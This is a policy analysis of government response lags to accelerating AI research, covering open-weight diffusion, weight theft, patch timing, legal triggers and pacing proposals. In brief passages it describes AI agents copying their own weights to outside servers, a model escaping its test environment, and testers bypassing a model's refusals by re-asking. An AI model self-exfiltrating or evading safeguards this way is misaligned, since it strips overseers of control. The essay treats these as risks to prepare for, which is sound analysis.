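Once inspectors have confirmed that a developer is obeying an order, only the effect lag remains. The order can slow progress well before it reduces risk. A company that stops its automated research slows down the same day, but the models it has already trained, and any copies outside the company, can still write malware or help somebody design a virus.

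### What a ban on training leaves running

A developer barred from starting new training runs can still improve its latest model by training it further on a particular skill (post-training), connecting it to better tools, or letting it work longer on each problem. A ban that applies only above a certain amount of computing power also weakens over time because, as Chan and colleagues point out, more efficient training methods let developers reach the same capability with less training.

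The government can still fix this by extending the order to post-training and internal use, because everything happens on machines the developer controls. Chan and colleagues suggest working out in advance, with data centre operators and AI companies, how to pause particular research jobs, so that officials don't have to shut down a whole site. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can also cut off individual users. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned accounts after people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and strengthened its safeguards based on what it found.

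### Copies outside the company

None of this works on a copy that somebody else runs. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. A government can order websites and cloud companies in its own country to stop offering such a model, but it can't delete the copies on private machines. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are out, the options of monitoring, restricting or withdrawing the model are "lost permanently". Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much, since users with the weights can often undo it easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again.

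Theft is just as hard to reverse. IFP writes that American AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced, state-backed groups from stealing their weights. A company may never discover the theft, and even if it does, its government can't check that the thief has deleted every copy. Clymer and colleagues warn that stolen systems can keep improving. They also consider AI agents that copy their own weights onto outside servers and become extremely dangerous only after months or years. A government could seize those servers, but it would have to find all of them, including any abroad.

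Competitors can also copy what a model does without getting its weights, by training their own models on its answers, which is called distillation. Companies can block accounts that collect answers in bulk, but some foreign developers buy records of conversations from legitimate users, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on distillation. If the government takes the original model offline, the copying stops, but competitors keep the models they have already trained.

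Research methods also spread when staff change jobs or publish papers, and no government can make people forget them. IFP estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability may be falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, a developer that knew the methods and had a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model within a year. A government can slow this down by restricting chips, but it can't reverse it.

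Not everyone who has a copy of a model can use it to speed up AI research. Someone with a downloaded model and a few servers can misuse it but can't run millions of automated researchers. An order covering the largest data centres could therefore slow AI progress quickly, even if the weights have been widely copied. The main exception is a foreign developer with both the weights and a lot of computing power.

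### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure the gap is to take an open model, find the earlier closed model that scored about the same, and count the months between them. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months in May 2026, using its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) have newer figures.

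| Source | Published | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capabilities | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capabilities | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of open models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber skills of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
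| Raschka | December 2026 | Scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

The range is wide partly because the tests differ. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat two of the best American models of the time at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That test showed no gap, but Epoch's broader cyber index puts the model six to seven months behind. AISI found a gap of four to five months on short tasks. It found a gap of up to seven months for GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but considers this weaker evidence.

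The lag also differs between open models. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Kimi. When the best models improve quickly, a gap of a few months can be a large gap in ability. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model on cyber tasks when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### An order that comes fifteen months late

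The government in the earlier example needs 19 months for its first three lags. If the model that starts the acceleration is already on sale in month 0 and open models trail by four months, anyone can download a comparable model in month 4. The government's order takes effect in month 19, which is 15 months too late to keep that capability inside a few companies. If open models trail by seven months, the order is 12 months too late.

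The measured gap is probably shorter than the time available, because it is counted from a closed model's release. If the developer has already used the model internally for three months, a measured gap of four months means seven months from the start of the acceleration.

The order could still keep newer models from spreading. If the gap stays at four months, the open models of month 19 match the leaders' models of month 15, so nobody else has caught up with the leaders' last four months of work. On the exponential path used earlier, in which progress reaches ten times today's pace after 18 months, those four months contain about 36 months of progress at today's pace, almost half of all the progress since month 0.

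But a constant gap means that open developers speed up as much as the leaders do. At the other extreme, they continue at today's pace.

| | Open developers speed up equally | Open developers stay at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| A match for the month-0 model becomes downloadable | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| In month 19, open models match the leaders' models of | Month 15 | Month 8 |
| Leaders' advantage in month 19, in progress at today's pace | 36 months | 66 months |

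In the second case, where the leaders pull away, the gap grows from four months to almost 11, so an order can contain much more of what they built later. But it still comes 15 months too late for the model that started the acceleration, because the leaders' later speed doesn't change how long others need to catch up with a model that already exists.

### Would the leaders pull away?

The best reason to expect a growing gap is computing power. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, which produces many of the strongest open models. If the pace of research depends on how many automated researchers a company can run, the leading companies will widen their lead because they can run far more. They might also keep their best models to themselves, so competitors couldn't train their own models to imitate the answers.

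The gap showed signs of growing in late November. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could reach nine months, up from an estimate of three to six in September, because of tighter rules on renting chips and better defences against distillation. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though the index had just changed its methods in a way that lowered Chinese models' standing slightly. Raschka's figure of 93 days for the same Kimi model, published about a week later, doesn't fit well with a growing gap.

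However, open models can also do research. In month 4 of the example, other developers get a model that matches the month-0 model. They can then start using it to automate their own work, though on fewer chips. Stealing a model could also close the gap overnight.

The evidence so far doesn't show that faster progress leaves open developers behind. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. The first strong open reasoning model came out only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it didn't fully catch up. But nobody has fully automated research yet, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in cyber skills that closed models made in April 2026.

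The truth is probably between the two columns. I expect the gap to widen if computing power drives the acceleration, but a government can't count on that.

### Why the effect lag could be the shortest

A new capability may at first exist at only one company, in data centres whose addresses the government knows. Switching off the model takes hours, whereas recognising a problem, deciding what to do and implementing the decision usually take months. If the alarm turns out to be false, the company can turn the model back on, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

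The effect lag would then be by far the shortest of the four, but this depends on how many organisations hold the weights when the government issues the order. Suppose each holder has a 95% chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 77% with five holders and 8% with 50. Once the weights are public, the government doesn't know whom to order.

In the 19-month example, an order that took effect in month 3 could switch off the month-0 model within hours. The same order in month 5 would leave downloadable equivalents running for as long as people wanted to use them. The inspectors could be equally fast in both cases, so working faster at this stage would gain the government almost nothing. The recognition, decision and implementation lags determine which month the order takes effect.

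The earlier stages therefore matter more than they would if the four lags simply added up. Saving a month there can remove an effect lag that would otherwise have no clear end, if the order then comes before the first copy gets out.

### Patches arrive faster than vaccines

If nobody can recall a model, the risk falls only when defences improve, so the effect lag depends on how quickly they improve. Chan and colleagues expect this pace to differ between fields. In largely digital fields such as cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attacks and defences.

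The web browser Firefox is the best example of fast defence. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in it, more than people had reported in any month of 2025. Anthropic reports that Firefox's maker, Mozilla, sent the fixes to hundreds of millions of users. In April, after getting early access to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

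But users are only safe once they install the fix, and attackers can study it to find the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working attacks from eight of them without help. From 21 fixes for the core of Windows, it built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Open models can do some of this too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public, but not yet in the version people use, into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

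Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update (*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). But attackers don't need the report if they can work out the flaw from the fix. Firefox has a dedicated security team and a quick way to send updates, which a hospital with old equipment lacks. Papadatos, a critic of open release, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Software defences can therefore keep pace with AI only where somebody installs them quickly.

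Open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified some of the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July asking policymakers not to ban open weights, partly for this reason. A ban could slow some defences as well as attacks, and it wouldn't remove the models people already have.

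Biology is harder. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but as Chan and colleagues point out, a virus copies itself and spreads, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Suppose designing a vaccine takes three months, testing and manufacturing take six, and vaccinating the population takes nine. If AI makes the design ten times as fast, the total falls only from 18 months to a little over 15.

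Whether AI helps novices make biological weapons is still disputed. IFP notes that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025, though models have kept improving on biology tests. If the help becomes substantial, the effect lag could last more than a year even after a perfectly enforced order, because people who already have the model could use it before the vaccine is ready.

### Remedies that have to come first

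Better security for weights could keep the effect lag short, but only if it is in place before anyone steals them. Clymer and colleagues think protection against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted work and go far beyond what leading developers do now. Companies would also have to protect the weights from their own AI agents. Chan and colleagues suggest running some automated research on isolated networks, so that a model that escapes its test environment can't send its weights anywhere.

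IFP wants the government to build a prototype data centre that meets one of the top two levels on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. It cites RAND's estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. The upper figure is about four times the yearly budget IFP recommends for CAISI, which seems modest for a facility that could hold a model too dangerous to leave at a company. However, the facility wouldn't be big enough for all of a frontier developer's work, and securing a model's weights doesn't stop competitors from imitating its answers.

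A longer lead would also help. IFP thinks that tighter chip controls could add several months, and it cites an industry estimate that anti-distillation measures could add about seven. In IFP's best case, the American lead might grow from about eight months to more than two years. If open models were 24 months behind, the order in month 19 would come five months before the first open model matched the month-0 model, instead of 15 months after. This case is optimistic and assumes that nobody steals the weights.

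Staged release is cheaper and quicker. A developer first gives a model to people who can use it to fix software, then sells access, and publishes the weights last, if at all. Mozilla got early access to Mythos Preview in this way. Axios reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and first let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws but too short for users who take months to update. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models so far, and the US government would struggle to impose a longer delay on a Chinese company.

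AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. IFP estimated that Chinese organisations would be able to widely deploy models as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, which left about four months to prepare. IFP recommends a three-year national programme that uses AI to find and fix flaws in open-source software, and another to translate insecure code into a safer programming language before 2030. Neither would be finished in four months, but each repair helps as soon as people install it. Governments could start with the software that hospitals, power grids and water systems depend on.

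For biology, IFP recommends checks on orders for synthetic DNA, an early-warning system for new diseases at $80 million a year, stocks of respirators and medicines, and factories kept ready to make new treatments. Ready factories would shorten the slow stages that AI can't speed up much, and respirators would protect people before any vaccine exists. A government can't quickly buy either one after an outbreak has started and every other country wants the same things.

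These defences would also help against ordinary criminals and natural pandemics, and they would let a government tolerate more capable models before it has to slow anything down. IFP argues that with more secure computer systems and faster ways to distribute fixes, the US government need not have restricted Mythos's deployment at all.

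## What each answer implies for preparedness

Protecting hospitals and power grids against copied models makes most sense if a government expects the effect lag to hold it back more than any other delay. Otherwise, the government should put its effort elsewhere.

| If this lag binds | Preparedness should favour |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Access to developers' internal data, and better measurement of the pace of research |
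| Decision | Agreements reached in advance, and powers delegated to an official |
| Implementation | Legal powers, trained staff and ways to check compliance |
| Effect | Early limits on how models spread, and stronger defences |

Some measures belong in several rows. Embedded evaluators, for example, can report an acceleration early and later check that the developer obeys an order. Pre-agreed triggers, a slower pace of research and the government's own use of AI also affect more than one lag.

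### Deciding before the warning

Agreeing on a trigger in advance means the argument about slowing AI research takes place before the warning, so an official later only has to establish that a developer has crossed the threshold.

Suppose that in the 21-month example a trigger cuts the decision from nine months to one, but officials need two more months of data to prove that the developer has crossed the threshold. The response then arrives in month 15. If the agency also hires and trains its staff before the trigger goes off, implementation might take two months instead of six, and the response would arrive in month 11, early enough for a 12-month window.

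Agreement may also be easier to reach in advance. IFP points out that people disagree about pacing partly because they predict different amounts of acceleration. If a limit takes effect only once AI research is going five times as fast, people who think that will never happen give up little by accepting it, and people who expect it get a limit when it matters. This compromise becomes harder once a developer is close to the threshold and knows the limit will apply to it.

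IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines with if-then rules of this kind, but they would be weaker than a real trigger because officials would only consider moving resources away from automated research if a developer crossed a threshold. IFP doesn't ask the government or companies to commit to any particular guidelines, and thinks the main value is in planning for the day after an explosion in capabilities. A written plan would save some time, but the argument about whether to use it would still come after the warning.

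### What a usable trigger specifies

The law has to specify an indicator and a threshold, who declares that a developer has crossed the threshold, what happens then, and how the response ends.

IFP gives several examples of possible indicators. An AI system might find an efficient attack on a widely used encryption method, or help someone make an effective biological weapon for less than a certain cost. Incidents with misbehaving models might cause a certain amount of harm, or models might improve faster than a certain rate. Experts can check fairly easily whether an attack on encryption works, but by then the capability exists and may have spread. The rate of improvement gives an earlier warning but is harder to measure.

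A law that sets a threshold needs to specify a standard of proof as well as a number. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A trigger set at 2 would not have gone off if the law used the central estimate or required the whole interval to be above 2, but it would have gone off if the interval only had to include 2. Legislators who agree on the number and leave the standard of proof for later will still have much of their argument to settle.

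A court can strike down an automatic trigger if the law puts the wrong official in charge of it. In 1985, the US Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts if the federal deficit exceeded a target and gave the comptroller general the job of determining them. A year later, in *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Supreme Court struck down the comptroller general's role because an official whom Congress can remove can't exercise executive power. An American AI trigger would probably need an official in the executive branch, who would answer to the president.

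The law could still make the limit start automatically unless that official stops it and publishes the reasons. An administration that opposed the limit would then have to say so in public, whereas under an ordinary delegated power it could block the limit by doing nothing.

The condition for ending the limit is also easy to get wrong. It makes more sense to end the limit when evaluators confirm that the developer has put certain safeguards in place than when the pace falls below the threshold. The limit itself will slow the developer down, so a condition based on pace would lift the limit and let the developer speed up and trigger it again.

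### A worked trigger for automated research

For example, the indicator for a hypothetical two-step trigger could be how much a developer's best internal models improved over the past six months, compared with the pace before the acceleration.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The 95% interval includes twice the old pace | The whole interval is above three times the old pace |
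| Who declares it | CAISI, from the embedded evaluators' measurements | CAISI, unless the commerce secretary publicly stops it |
| What follows | Monthly instead of quarterly measurements, and a plan for moving computing power away from automated research | The developer carries out the plan until progress is down to twice the old pace |
| How it ends | After two measurements below the threshold | When evaluators confirm the required safeguards, or after 90 days unless Congress renews it |

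The first step requires little evidence because a false alarm would lead to little more than some extra measurements. An estimate like METR's for Anthropic would already have triggered that step.

On the exponential path used earlier, progress is ten times as fast after 18 months. If measurements are about as uncertain as METR's, a developer crosses the first threshold in month 5, and the next quarterly measurement detects this in month 6. The developer crosses the second threshold only in month 13, because the indicator averages over six months and its whole uncertainty interval has to be above three. By then the actual pace is more than five times the old one. Monthly measurements would trigger the second step in month 14, and quarterly ones in month 15.

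Lowering the second threshold from three to two would trigger it in month 11, but would also cause more false alarms. The delay from averaging would remain. A shorter averaging period would reduce that delay, but a single unusually good model could then look like an acceleration.

As AI improves, the tests will also stop giving reliable measurements, as METR's tasks already have for the longest time horizons. The law could therefore define what the indicator should measure and let CAISI replace the tests. Developers would lobby over each replacement, which is one reason to run the old and new tests side by side for a while.

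### Promises that get rewritten

The main objection to triggers is that people accept them while they seem remote and rewrite them when following them would require a sacrifice. In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

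Anthropic had written the pledge, would have judged for itself whether the condition applied, and could change the text at any time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still says the company would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely (quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland, 2026), but Anthropic would judge that for itself too.

The usual reply is that public law is harder to revise. A company can't change a statute by itself. Congress has to repeal it in public, with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A statute also covers competitors in the same country, which removes part of the reason for Anthropic's change. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk depends on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

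Triggers in American budget law suggest that the reply is partly right. The law that created the 2011 deficit committee required automatic spending cuts if the committee failed to agree. The committee failed, and although hardly anyone in Congress had wanted the cuts, they started in March 2013 after Congress had postponed them by two months. Congress softened them that December. The 1985 law held up less well, because Congress relaxed its targets in 1987 and replaced the system in 1990.

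Legislators do rewrite triggers, but it takes them months or years. Being open to rewriting is a serious weakness in a budget trigger, but a trigger that limits AI research may still be good enough, because a limit that lasts nine months could cover much of a short response window.

Executive action is easier to undo. In January 2024 the Biden administration used the 1950 Defense Production Act to collect information from frontier developers. That September it proposed a rule requiring continuing reports, but IFP notes that the government never finalised it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

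But a law that is hard to revise is also hard to pass, and if legislators make a mistake, such as choosing a bad threshold, they may not be able to correct it in time.

### Pacing as a way to gain time

A government can try to make the window longer instead of shortening its own lags. Amodei made the best-known case for this in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment (making models reliably do what people intend).

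Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify companies' safety practices, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on standards and on limits to unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He expected some of the coordination between companies to need government support because it is legally difficult. (Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals.)

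Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted pacing for a different reason, to give society enough time to "harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both reasons matter for choosing a limit, because alignment research needs access to capable models, while hospitals mostly need time to install fixes. A pause in training could therefore help hospitals more than it helps alignment researchers.

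The developers' employees were more cautious than either in their July letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. thezvi supports the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and stresses that the letter doesn't call for a change of pace now.

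The time a limit could gain depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose the window closes when models reach the capability they would have in month 18 of the exponential path without a limit, and that a limit holds every developer to twice the old pace.

| Limit takes effect | Pace just before | Window closes | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | 2 times | Month 37 | 19 months |
| Month 12 | 4.6 times | Month 33 | 15 months |
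| Month 15 | 6.8 times | Month 27 | 9 months |
| Month 17 | 8.8 times | Month 22 | 4 months |

The limit would gain Amodei's extra year only if it took effect by about month 13. To gain two years, the government would need a tighter limit. The second step of the worked trigger, in month 14, would gain almost 12 months if the developer complied at once and Congress kept renewing the limit.

A government has to recognize the speedup, decide how to respond and implement its decision before compulsory pacing gains it any time. Companies could start pacing sooner if they agreed among themselves.

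The table also assumes that developers abroad obey. IFP estimates that Chinese developers are eight months behind American ones. If only American companies slowed down and Chinese developers continued on the same path, Chinese models would reach the critical capability in month 26. The United States would gain at most eight months, however early the slowdown began.

Lifland, who works on AI forecasts and plans at the AI Futures Project, considers even Amodei's extra year or two far too short. He expects reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead is nowhere near that long, he thinks international coordination is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume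 research as slowly as possible without losing the race.

This plan wouldn't have to wait for proof of an acceleration, so it would nearly remove the recognition lag. But governments would have to make the decision they find hardest when the evidence is weakest. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also criticizes Amodei's own position, arguing that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence leads other companies to race as well.

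### What pacing would cost

Amodei mentions in his September essay that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, some patients would die because of a delay of a year or two.

The size of the loss depends on what would happen without the limit. In the table above, progress continues at twice the old pace, so a cure could still come sooner than if AI research had never sped up, though up to 19 months later than with no limit. People who expect enormous benefits from an unlimited acceleration will consider that delay a serious loss, while people who expect it to end in disaster will consider the delay well worth accepting.

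IFP tries to reduce the losses from pacing by making it conditional. Developers would shift resources to customers, applications and safety only if automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk. Companies and patients would lose almost nothing if that never happened, and if it did, hospitals and laboratories might get more use out of existing models. IFP doesn't estimate how much of the loss this would make up, and a biology model built with the spare computing power might still be worse than the general model the developer would otherwise have trained.

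### Governments that use AI themselves

*Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. If AI speeds up companies, perhaps it could speed up government too.

The US government has been slow to adopt AI. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a Forethought report, found that private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would have to govern AI.

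Acceleration widens the gap between an agency's tools and the newest AI, even if the agency doesn't get any slower. An agency whose tools are always a year old is normally 12 months of progress behind. On the exponential path, the same agency in month 18 is behind by about 61 months of progress at the old pace.

Vaintrob's examples suggest that AI could shorten the recognition lag by helping government scientists test new models faster, and the implementation lag by letting export officials check compliance automatically. Legislators could also use AI to find possible compromises and spot conflicts between a bill and existing laws, but this would probably save less time. If a nine-month decision takes one month of drafting and eight of bargaining, drafting ten times as fast saves less than a month. Vaintrob acknowledges that polarisation, poor judgement and selfish choices also limit how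 well a government responds.

Governments take a risk when they depend on the companies they have to regulate. In June 2026 Anthropic reportedly had half a dozen engineers at the National Security Agency working on offensive cyber operations, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models that month, so the government was evidently willing to act against a supplier. It might hesitate more if an order would switch off the model its own inspectors were using, so agencies should be able to change suppliers quickly.

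A regulator also can't simply trust a model's assessment of the research that produced it. Chan and colleagues recommend using AI in policymaking to help institutions respond faster, but they consider reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved problem.

Vaintrob worries that an agency that adopts AI slowly now may end up adopting it in a rush during a crisis, with less testing and less bargaining power. She recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying purchasing and putting government data in order, which make adoption faster and safer. She also warns that agencies will drop burdensome safeguards in an emergency, so the government should choose a few strong ones that are easy to follow. As a fallback, it could arrange for teams of outside AI experts to be ready to join agencies at short notice.

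### Which lags the published plans attack

IFP's report contains 23 recommendations in seven areas. IFP doesn't sort them by lag, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Area | Recommendations | Lag they mainly attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Recognition |
| Government capacity | 3 | Recognition, and partly implementation |
| Guidelines for rapid progress | 1 | Decision |
| Verification | 6 | Implementation |
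| Resilience | 2 | Effect |
| Extending the US lead | 7 | Effect |
| International cooperation | 2 | Decision, and partly implementation |

The plan clearly neglects the decision lag. Only three recommendations mainly address it, and none would commit anyone to act. The seven on the US lead could give a government more time, but they don't make it more likely to use that time. These counts don't measure how important each recommendation is, since increasing CAISI's budget eightfold counts as a single recommendation.

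IFP devotes six recommendations to verification technology but doesn't propose a law that would let an official slow down automated research. It thinks the government could enforce limits on American companies by threatening legal action, but the companies would have to be breaking a law.

Chan and colleagues cover more stages in less detail. Their three priorities are seeing how far companies have automated their research, finding ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. Reporting and auditing would shorten the recognition lag, tools to pause particular research jobs would shorten the implementation lag, and medical countermeasures would shorten the effect lag. For the decision lag, they suggest AI tools, emergency plans and war games.

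They argue that governments should prepare in advance and activate the preparations as evidence emerges, which is close to the idea of a trigger. But they don't propose a threshold or say who would activate the preparations. They also don't specify either for their possible limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period. A government that made every preparation on the list could still spend nine months arguing about whether to activate them.

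*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) took a similar approach two years earlier, dividing an emergency into detection, escalation and response. Escalation, in which officials understand the danger and inform senior people, falls within the recognition lag. The paper is strongest here. It recommends monthly interviews with researchers at the leading companies, a hotline whose staff know what an AI emergency looks like, and an office that can alert the president. Wasil and colleagues worried that a senior official might dismiss a warning because they didn't understand why faster AI research is a security threat at all.

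One scenario starts with a model that has made a company's research two to three times as fast. Its successor raises this to about ten times, and some employees are alarmed but don't know whom to tell. Within 48 hours of detecting the warning signs, the government is supposed to halt the model's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts.

The plan is weakest on how the government would halt anything in 48 hours. Wasil and colleagues write that, before an emergency, the government may need to know where the data centres are and have the authority to shut them down, but they leave the details to future work. Their plan therefore neglects the implementation lag most. It is more concrete about the decision lag than either of the later plans, because it recommends red lines that would activate emergency plans, along with flowcharts and contact lists.

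### What to do first

Some preparations are worth paying for even if AI research never speeds up. Earlier, saving a month in advance made sense if its cost C was less than pK, the chance of an acceleration times the cost of saving the same month in an emergency. If the measure also brings a benefit B in ordinary times, the condition becomes

C − B < pK

When B is larger than C, the government doesn't need to estimate p. Fixing insecure software, detecting new diseases and hiring people who can test AI models probably meet this condition. People who disagree completely about an intelligence explosion could support all of these measures.

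A measure can pass this test and still take effect too late to help in an acceleration. IFP wants more electricity for data centres, partly to preserve the American lead, but it cites a finding that new transmission projects take about ten years on average. Such projects may be good for the economy without helping a government that has one to three years to act.

Other preparations do little on their own. Even a perfect indicator doesn't slow anything if no official has the power to respond. Officials may not use an emergency power, or may use it on the wrong target, if nobody can measure what companies are doing. Negotiators may need verification tools to reach an agreement, but the tools don't produce one by themselves. For these measures, the government should identify the missing piece without which the others are useless, and fund it before improving the pieces it already has.

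Governments should start measuring the pace of AI progress now, even if they think another delay would hold them back most. To show that progress has sped up, evaluators need to know how fast it was before. METR could make its comparison at Anthropic only because the company had older data. A government that starts collecting figures in the middle of an acceleration will have no baseline of its own.

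Legislators should write a trigger before measurements are perfect, because the companies closest to the threshold will resist the trigger more as they near it. They could pass the first step early, since it mostly requires more frequent data, and use that data to set the threshold for the second. Hiring can begin at the same time.

Wasil and colleagues also recommend regular emergency drills. In a drill, CAISI could report an invented measurement above the threshold, and officials would then have to find the right people, check the legal authority, draft an order and get it to the developer's engineers. This would show whether officials can reach the people they need, but not how long the real argument would take, because politicians would behave differently if billions of dollars were at stake.
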